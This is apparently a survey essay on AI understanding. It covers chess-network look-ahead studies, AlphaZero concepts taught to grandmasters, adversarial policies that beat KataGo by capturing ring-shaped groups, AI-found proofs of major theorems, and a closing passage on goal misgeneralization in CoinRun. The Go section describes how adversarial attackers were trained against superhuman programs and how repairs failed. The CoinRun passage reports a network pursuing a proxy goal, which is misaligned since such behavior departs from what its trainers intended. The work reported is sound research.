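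For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the changed square and the squares of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. The third move's square therefore mattered far more than even the most important of those 61.

They also found that one attention component in the twelfth layer often carries some of this information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The component has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, which set how much each square draws on each of the others. Setting just the number for that pair of squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting all the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

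Other components follow the moves of a particular piece, so a "rook" component connects squares that a rook could travel between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook components from passing on information from the square the rook would move to, which should hide what it would do from there. In puzzles that continued past the third move, blocking the components for the piece that made that move reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the components for other pieces made little difference.

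A simple probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what the network had learned in training.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move in these puzzles and uses it to choose the present one. But the puzzles were not typical. The researchers had kept only hard ones that Leela solved, and in 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere. The study therefore doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. It also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so it can't show whether Leela compares alternatives.

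In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) probed the same network and found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, although accuracy for the seventh was low. In 609 puzzles, Leela had no clear preference between two good first moves. Disturbing the square of one move made Leela more likely to play the other, and disturbing a later square in that move's line often had the same effect. This suggests that the network weighs alternatives.

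In some puzzles, the component that carried information from the third move to the first did the same for the fifth move. It seemed to respond to a particular relation between squares, whether that relation occurred in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. That looks more like a general procedure than a separate trick for each distance. But the results varied greatly with the type of puzzle, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns. A network that had learned the typical shape of a sacrifice might also mark the square where the checkmate usually follows. Cruz proposes that future work try to distinguish the two by testing whether the look-ahead still works when the rules of chess change slightly.

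### Solutions that the network finds and rejects

Jenner's group left out the puzzles that Leela failed, so they missed a revealing kind of mistake, in which an earlier layer has the right move but the final output is wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would have chosen if its calculation had stopped at an earlier layer. Using nearly the same selection rules as the earlier study, they found 8,648 puzzles with this kind of mistake, which they call "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

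Most of the forgotten solutions (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, and almost half led to checkmate. Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Like AlphaZero, Leela estimates who will win, and in 97% of these puzzles it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose.

The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them, they got similar though somewhat weaker results, and a probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. They suspected that the last layers favoured safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in positions that call for a sacrifice. To test this, they adjusted the activity of a late layer so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same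 adjustment led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved.

The training objective doesn't seem to explain these failures. Leela learns to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles, but when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average. Training would have rewarded the solution if these positions had come up, which they probably never did. The complete program also finds the right moves when its search is switched on and has enough time.

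These puzzles fit Queloz and Beckmann's view that understanding requires that sound circuitry control the output. Leela's look-ahead is sound enough to find the sacrifice, but a general bias toward caution determines the move. A tester who saw only the wrong move would underestimate what the network had computed, and studying the look-ahead alone would lead a researcher to expect better play.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

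McGrath's study examined concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions.

They assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activity, like the features in language models. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line it had considered. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ its activity at the same step of the worse one. They looked for the vector *v* with the smallest total size of entries such that

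*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

The concept is then at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the worse one. Keeping the entries small makes most of them zero, which removes irrelevant information. The researchers reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoided, such as losing a piece.

Many directions found this way could be meaningless, so the researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. Another network had to improve at positions involving the concept after learning from examples, and the concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

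In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 so it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as moving pieces across the whole board, and say that labels like this oversimplify it.

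The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The share of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move rose from 0% to 42% for one player, and from 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44% for the others. These percentages fit sets of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one puzzle.

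All four players improved, but the gains were small and could partly reflect luck or easier puzzles in the second set. The player who gained most had started with none right, so that player's score could not have fallen. The players may also have learned what sort of move AlphaZero tends to play without learning the particular concepts. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), cautiously says that the results "suggest an improvement" and adds that the grandmasters' comments showed understanding and appreciation of AlphaZero's plans.

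If the concepts did transfer, AlphaZero has learned something more general than good moves for particular positions, because the grandmasters had to apply the concepts to positions they had not seen. It would also be something people can understand, even though centuries of human play had not produced it. This would support the claim that AlphaZero has functional understanding of chess, and make it harder to attribute its strength only to the speed of its search.

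Transfer to grandmasters is weaker evidence that AlphaZero understands why its moves are good. People can learn from things that understand nothing, as botanists learn from plants. AlphaZero supplied only examples, and the grandmasters may have worked out the reasons for themselves.

The look-ahead experiments bear more directly on this kind of grasp, if it means being able to tell what would happen under different circumstances. Leela's record of a rook on h4 concerns a move that nobody has made yet, and disturbing such records makes Leela less likely to choose the move that prepares for the later one. To that extent, the network represents the reason for its move as well as the move itself. But it can't state the reason, and it may be able to work out consequences only under the rules it was trained on.

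## Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple strategies

AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, in 2016, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn to play on the third line to gain territory and on the fourth to gain influence, so the move went against very old advice. Lyre (2019) writes in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* that it confused Lee and soon proved crucial to AlphaGo's victory. Lee later said AlphaGo had shown that "moves humans may have thought are creative, were actually conventional". The Korean Go association gave the program its highest rank, partly for its creative play.

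### Move 37 and animal insight

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, compares AlphaGo with animals that seem to solve problems by insight. In one test, food hangs from a perch on a string that is too long for a raven to pull up in one go. Some ravens pull up a length, hold it down with a foot and pull again on their very first trial. Psychologists who call this insight usually credit the bird with the ability to try out actions in its head and with general knowledge of how objects behave, which it can apply to things it has never used before.

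Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first ability. It searches through possible continuations before choosing a move, and by exploring moves it has rarely tried, it can find good ones that it would not have found from training alone.

AlphaGo lacks the second ability. In Tibetan Go, a player scores extra for occupying all four corner points. People who know ordinary Go can adapt to this, but AlphaGo can't, because its training and input fit only the standard game. Halina concludes that AlphaGo does not have the kind of insight that animals may have. She still thinks it achieved what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes how people think about a whole subject. For example, players had long repeated that "the second line is the route to defeat", but AlphaGo often played there to its advantage.

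AlphaGo clearly changed how people think about Go, and grandmasters later seem to have learned new ideas from AlphaZero's chess, but these effects on human players are weak evidence of what the programs themselves understood. Halina's example of a crow called Betty shows the risk of relying on one impressive act. In 2002 researchers reported that Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food, apparently by insight. Others later found that crows of her species naturally make hooked tools in the wild. To find out how much ability lies behind a brilliant move, researchers also need to test the program on positions that might expose its limits.

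### Meaning inside a game

Lyre asks whether AlphaGo knows what it is doing when it places a stone. A Go stone, like a chess knight, gets its meaning entirely from its role in the game, whereas the word "tree" refers to something outside language. Lyre therefore thinks grounding in the outside world is not an issue for AlphaGo.

On this view, AlphaGo would need internal states that pick out the patterns that matter in Go and influence its moves in the right way. Lyre gives the example of an earlier DeepMind program that learned the video game Breakout from the pixels on the screen. It had no contact with real balls or rackets, but it could still have the concepts of "ball" and "racket" if its network picked out those recurring shapes and linked them to how they behave in the game. He expects that researchers could find out whether it did by analysing the network.

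This is a good answer to the objection that a Go program has no contact with the world, but it also means that lack of contact can't explain the program's mistakes. Whether a group of stones will survive depends only on the rules and the position, so a program that gets a simple case wrong lacks some grasp of Go itself.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. If the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. Most living groups are safe because they enclose two separate empty points, and the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture the group. A group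 that cannot escape capture is dead, even while it is still on the board.

A cyclic group is a closed ring of stones around some enemy stones. Other enemy stones can surround the ring from outside, though it may look strong because it has trapped the stones inside. The two sides then race to capture each other. Suppose a black ring has three liberties left, the white stones inside it have four, and they share none. White wins the race even if Black moves first, because after three moves each, White has filled the ring's last liberty while the stones inside still have one. Black loses the entire ring, which may run across much of the board.

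Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The attacking program began with random weights and played against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, without access to the network's weights. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

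The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This win arguably rested on a technicality, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open and trained another attacker. The new attacker won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games to this second attacker. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any person, it lost 95.7% of its games, although the attacker searched only 600. At ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72%. The attacker had learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well, and it lost even to amateurs.

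The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn to carry it out without a computer's help and consistently beat superhuman programs.

Self-play can expose a program's weaknesses, but it may not expose this one because both sides share the same misjudgement. If both evaluate an endangered ring as safe, the opponent won't try to capture it, and the games will contain few examples of such captures to learn from.

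### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began trying to fix this weakness by starting a small share of its self-play games (at first 0.08%) from positions with ring-shaped (cyclic) groups. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers that beat it by capturing slightly different kinds of rings. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. After the developers added examples of that attack to the training, another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, using a larger, more elongated ring.

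Tseng and colleagues also tried a longer contest, in which they trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. The final version could beat all the earlier attackers, but not the last one:

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
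| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |

The retrained programs in the table still lost often, even with far more search than they need to beat the best people. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final version, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. The table doesn't measure a steady rate of improvement, because the attackers and the amount of search vary.

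Retraining against rings left other weaknesses in place. Tseng and colleagues found an attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

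The researchers at first suspected that the network's design might make KataGo vulnerable to cyclic attacks. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, whereas a ring can span the board. They therefore trained a Go program of professional strength with a transformer, the design behind language models, in which attention can connect any two points directly. Cyclic attacks also beat this program, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that self-play was a likely cause of the vulnerability.

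Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success by alternating the two designs within one network. They played 30 games against the original attacker from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. A standard convolutional network lost 70.44% of these games, and the mixed network lost 23.91%.

They also had each network predict who would own every point at the end of the game, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. In one position, the standard network predicted that Black would own a doomed black ring, while the mixed network correctly predicted White. Across all the games, the average squared error was 2.58 for the standard network and 1.07 for the mixed network. A completely wrong prediction has a squared error of (1 − (−1))² = 4, so these averages are equivalent to being completely wrong about 65% and 27% of the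 points and exactly right about the rest. Those percentages are close to the percentages of games the two networks lost, which suggests that they lost because they misjudged the ring.

This is progress, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's retrained versions also held up against the original attacker until someone trained a new one. The study also weakens the argument that self-play causes the misjudgment, because both of its networks learned from a million games between strong human players, and the standard one still misjudged the rings. The cause may be that rings in danger are rare in ordinary games, whether humans or programs play them.

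### A missing concept or a gap in one

Tseng and colleagues say that leading Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs learn easily. One could go further and claim that the programs never had the concept of a living group, only a large stock of patterns that usually go with survival.

The failed repairs support this claim. Someone who has seen one ring captured can usually save the next, even if it differs in a way that defeated the retrained programs, such as having a smaller group of stones inside it. The programs seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring instead of what puts any ring in danger.

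But a program with no concept of a living group could hardly beat professionals. Go games constantly depend on which groups will survive, and KataGo predicts this well enough to win from positions it has never seen. Finding its weakness also took a specially trained opponent. A collection of patterns that works in so many positions does most of what we would expect a concept to do.

KataGo therefore more plausibly has the concept but fails to apply it in some positions, much as people usually see lengths correctly but misjudge them in certain drawings. Two equal lines look unequal if one has arrowheads that point outwards and the other has arrowheads that point inwards. This illusion shows only that the visual system relies on methods that sometimes fail, not that people can't see length.

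A Go network could have a similar problem. Suppose it estimated a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. This might work well for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the information could travel all the way round and be counted twice. The network would then overestimate the ring's safety. This is only an illustration, and KataGo's network may work differently.

Go networks also have trouble with ladders, a fairly simple pattern for people, in which one player chases a stone across the board in a zigzag. Ju and colleagues trained probes to predict from their networks' activations whether the stone would escape. The probes were right 59.15% of the time for the standard network and 80.01% for the mixed one. KataGo's designers avoided part of this problem by marking in the network's input which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. Rings may therefore belong to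 a wider class of patterns that are easy for people to follow but hard for these networks to evaluate without search.

The comparison with illusions understates KataGo's weakness, because people have better ways to correct for an illusion. A person who distrusts their eyes can measure the lines. KataGo's closest equivalent is its search, which applies the capture rule exactly. More search does help, but the network guides it. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search will spend little time on moves that would save it, and may find the danger only when it is too late. People can also remember that a certain kind of drawing misleads them, whereas KataGo has to be retrained, and can then still misjudge a slightly different ring.

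KataGo therefore has functional understanding of which groups live and die in most positions that arise in ordinary play. The rings count against the claim that its network also grasps *why* groups die. Anyone who knew that a group dies when it runs out of liberties could apply this to a ring as easily as to a straight line. The network misjudges rings even though the rule is simple, much as language models misread altered versions of familiar stories. Halina expected such programs to fail when the rules changed, but the cyclic attack shows that they can also fail under the usual rules.

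### Shin Jinseo's match with KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, so he started each game with two black stones on the board. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

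Shin lost the first game, on 17 July. He said afterwards that KataGo's third move had taken him completely by surprise and ruined his preparation. He made a small mistake on move 90, which KataGo exploited at once, and he resigned after losing a large group. In practice, Shin had beaten KataGo with three handicap stones but never with two.

He won the second game, on 19 July, by 4.5 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the two stones at about 17 points and says Shin protected this lead by choosing a long, well-studied opening sequence, which settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. On 21 July he won the third game by 11.5 points and the match by two games to one, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports.

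Some later coverage made it sound as if humans had retaken the lead. In September, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* left the handicap out of its headline and called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although people using the cyclic attack had beaten it years earlier. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more carefully described Shin as the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, though with two stones.

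The handicap measures how much stronger KataGo is. 信報財經新聞 puts Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99%, presumably assuming that both sides play equally well from then on. If the best human player starts with that advantage and still loses one game in three, he is clearly the weaker player. The match suggests that KataGo is about two stones stronger at these time limits.

Three games cannot measure it precisely. If Shin's real chance of winning each game was *p*, his chance of winning at least two of the three was

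*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

If *p* is one third, this is about 26%, so he could well have won the match even if KataGo was the favourite in every game.

Shin's win reveals little about what KataGo understands. He played excellent Go and kept the lead he was given, and a program can lose from that far behind without misjudging anything. The cyclic attacker, by contrast, beat KataGo from a level start, although amateurs could beat the attacker.

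## Mathematical proofs and research by AI

In October and November 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The problems weren't designed to test machines, and the models couldn't have read the proofs in training because none were known. A shortcut that usually gives the right answer wouldn't have been enough, because every step of a proof has to be correct. Unlike test results, however, the announced proofs don't show how often the models fail, because companies may say little about the problems their models don't solve.

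### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *t*, roughly one number in ln *t* is prime, and adding up these proportions gives an estimate, li(*x*), of how many primes there are up to *x*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the function

ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about how the primes are spread out. Riemann extended it to complex numbers and conjectured that, apart from a simple and well-understood family, all the points where it equals zero lie on a single line. If so, the true number of primes up to *x*, *N*(*x*), always stays close to the estimate. For every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

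|*N*(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln *x* / 8π

For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million and the estimate is about 78,628, a gap of 130. The formula allows a gap of up to about 550. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true".

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of the work, which took about six weeks. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

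His main example concerns a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a related theorem about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, so if each solution is a root ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians find repeated roots by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no derivative, so it was unclear how to do the same for the primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetitions with a chain of "theta lifts", operations from another part of number theory. Claude suggested that the chain for primes up to *X* should have √*X* links, or a thousand for primes up to a million.

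If this account is right, Claude contributed ideas as well as routine calculation. The account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for Claude's developer. But he also says he knew little about some of the theory in the final argument, so he is unlikely to have supplied those parts himself.

He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proved exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's standard library. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a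 false proof.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves the same theorems and passed all his checks. The theorems include a broader form of the hypothesis, for a family of functions similar to Riemann's.

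### Two theorems about computation

The Unique Games Conjecture is about how hard it is to find approximate answers. One example is dividing the people in a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible are between the groups. A known method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October, along with hundreds of other results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs.

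Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes the messages she sent him after looking at the paper. Proofs in this area depend on codes, which are ways of writing a proposed solution with so much redundancy that reading a few symbols is enough to detect most errors. Moshkovitz said that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a complicated recursive construction, unlike the codes researchers already had. She also said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI.

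The third result, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are sums of the same products, except that some products in the determinant have a minus sign. The minus signs make it possible to find the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table in about *n*³ steps. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no formula-like procedure could find the permanent in a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

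Anthropic released an AI proof of this on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later the same day. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations is at least

exp(*c*(ln *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(ln *n*)^(1/3))

for some constant *c*. The exponent on the right grows without limit as *n* does, so it eventually overtakes any fixed power. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker result. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the true difficulty may be much greater than either proof shows.

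### Why these are not stored answers

A model could not have retrieved these proofs, because nobody had written them. A lookup table like Block's table of conversations could have produced them only if they were already in it. The only known rival to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an unfinished, unpublished draft by a human, Alessandro Maria Masullo. It ran to more than 900 pages and, according to Mowshowitz, took a different approach.

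The parts of a proof can still come from earlier work. In October the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo complained that someone had to reverse-engineer some other examples Claude had found to discover that they exploited work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, on a mathematicians' forum). The complaint is fair as a point about credit but weaker as an argument against understanding, since mathematicians also build on one another's work, and choosing which results to combine can be the hard part.

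In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search with which the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Search must have played a large part, but it can't have been unguided. Even with only ten possible continuations at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 steps, and the short version of this proof runs to 76,000 lines. Something had to select the few continuations worth trying, as AlphaZero's network does in chess, so AlphaZero is a better comparison than Deep Blue.

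Lean also makes the search easier by reporting any step that fails, so a model can correct its mistakes as it goes. The models that Apple's researchers tested on the Tower of Hanoi had no such feedback and had to list a thousand moves without a mistake. A long, correct proof is therefore good evidence that a model can make progress on a problem when something else catches its mistakes, but not that it rarely makes them.

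The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, uses an old insult to language models ironically, and Aaronson had to explain this to readers who took it literally. The proofs refute the popular version of the insult, that models only repeat what they have read.

### Finding, checking and explaining

Someone can prove a theorem without explaining why it is true. Take the fact that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof notes that it holds for *n* = 1, and that adding the next odd number to *n*² always gives the next square:

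*n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)²

This proves the theorem, but you have to know the answer before you start. You can also picture a square of *n* rows of *n* dots. To make the next larger square, you add a row of *n* dots along the bottom, a column of *n* dots down one side and one dot in the corner, which comes to 2*n* + 1. The picture shows where the odd numbers come from, and it might lead you to ask what happens with cubes. Lean would accept either argument once someone had written it out in full, but it doesn't test whether one is more enlightening.

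The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis took weeks to find and a day to check, but the work of explaining it has barely begun. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a version in ordinary language ran to 60,000 pages. Alpöge did not publish it because he didn't think he could produce anything readable, and he expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, the Clay Mathematics Institute (2026), which offers a million dollars for the problem, called the proof a moment of enormous historic significance. It expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and its prize rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

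It is too early to tell how much mathematicians will learn from the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that problems like this are valuable because solving them probably requires either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Tao and judges that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains such ideas. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new type of mathematics. But the link between Stepanov's method and theta lifts sounds like a new connection. The code in the Unique Games proof is more clearly new, since an expert in the subject did not recognise it. Moshkovitz suspected, however, that a proof with a more natural code might also exist, and such a proof might explain more.

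### Can the models explain and reuse the proofs?

A model may understand a proof it wrote even if mathematicians find the proof hard to read, since people also write up good ideas badly. Asking the model about the proof afterwards is more informative than judging how readable it is.

Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra what the Unique Games paper had established about its new code. Astra combined claims scattered through the paper into reasonable statements that correct encodings nearly always pass the test and that bad ones seldom do. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the whole proof and got one, according to *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he co-writes.

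The proof was new, so neither model could have been reciting a textbook. By contrast, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive guide by Claude Fable 5.2, explains the zeta function very clearly, but Claude could draw on many earlier explanations. Still, Astra and Claude had the paper to work from, and reorganising an argument takes less understanding than finding one. In Fortnow's case, one model found the proof and another explained it. Claude's account of its own addition showed that a model's ability to describe a correct method is weak evidence that it used that method.

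The Riemann proof has been harder to explain. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to draft a guide for readers who know classical number theory, and it was 265 pages long two days after the announcement. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but relies on the Lean code rather than proving any of them outright. This early draft is weak evidence of what the models could do with more time. Explanations like this must also be checked separately, because Lean certifies the code, not the accompanying prose.

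There is better evidence that models can reuse the ideas. Claude, with help from Sernau and his colleagues, shortened the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000. This required finding out which parts were needed and which could share a common argument. The first item in Alpöge's timeline is a result that OpenAI had released on 6 October, so an idea from one AI proof contributed to another within weeks, although it was a person who noticed the connection.

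A proof of VP ≠ VNP would allow a sharper test of whether a model grasps why a theorem holds. In some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so 1 and −1 are the same number, and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. Any correct proof that the permanent is hard to compute must therefore fail in those systems. A model that understood its own proof should be able to identify the step that fails and explain why. Doing so requires knowing what would happen under different assumptions, which checking the proof in Lean would not show.

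### Research judgement

Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone knows whether they will work. A finished proof is only indirect evidence of this ability, because it leaves out the approaches that the model or its human partner tried and dropped.

Claude judged its own prospects poorly. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which it put the chance of such an effort proving the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Human forecasts were not much better. Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI assistance, and that expert forecasters gave AI a 10% chance of solving any further problem on the Clay Institute's list by the end of the year.

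Judgement of this kind may be harder to train than skill at proving theorems. A model can train on millions of mathematical problems with checkable answers, but nobody can quickly check whether one research proposal was better than another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Williams says the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

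A bad forecast doesn't show that models lack judgement altogether. Choosing a chain of √*X* theta lifts was a judgement about which approach would work, made before anyone had the proof. Models may have good judgement in areas where their training gave repeated feedback on which choices succeed, and much less elsewhere. Human mathematicians' judgement also depends on experience, but most people who could prove such theorems could also tell a promising project from a weak one in a neighbouring field. We can't assume the same of a model that proves them.

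### Why a proof does not settle grounding or consciousness

Mathematical objects, like chess pieces, are defined mostly by their relations to one another. A prime number is any number that fits the definition, so a model can find one without perceiving the physical world. The proofs therefore show that a system can reach the highest level in such a subject, regardless of how its words are connected to the world. They don't help to decide whether the word "coconut" means anything to a model that has only read about coconuts. Bender and Koller could accept all these theorems and still hold that text alone is not enough for meaning.

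Searle could accept these results too and still deny that the systems understand mathematics. The program that checks a Lean proof compares symbols with rules, step by step, much as the man in the Chinese room does, and few people would say that it understands the Riemann hypothesis. Finding a proof takes far more than checking one, but Searle meant his argument to cover any program, however capable, and the replies to it are the same as before.

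A proof does not show what finding it felt like, or whether it felt like anything. Mathematicians often describe a moment when an argument suddenly makes sense, and Alpöge wrote about his own delight in working with Claude. But the 17 million lines would be just as correct if Claude had felt nothing.

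## What it would be for a system to have its own goals

Once trained, a network runs without the objective used to train it. Training favours networks that score well on that objective in the training situations. A network can do that by pursuing the objective, by pursuing something that usually goes along with it, or by following habits that have no aim. To find out which, researchers have to test the trained network in situations where these three possibilities would produce different behaviour.

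### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from the left of each level past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to a reward. Only reaching the coin gave a reward. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

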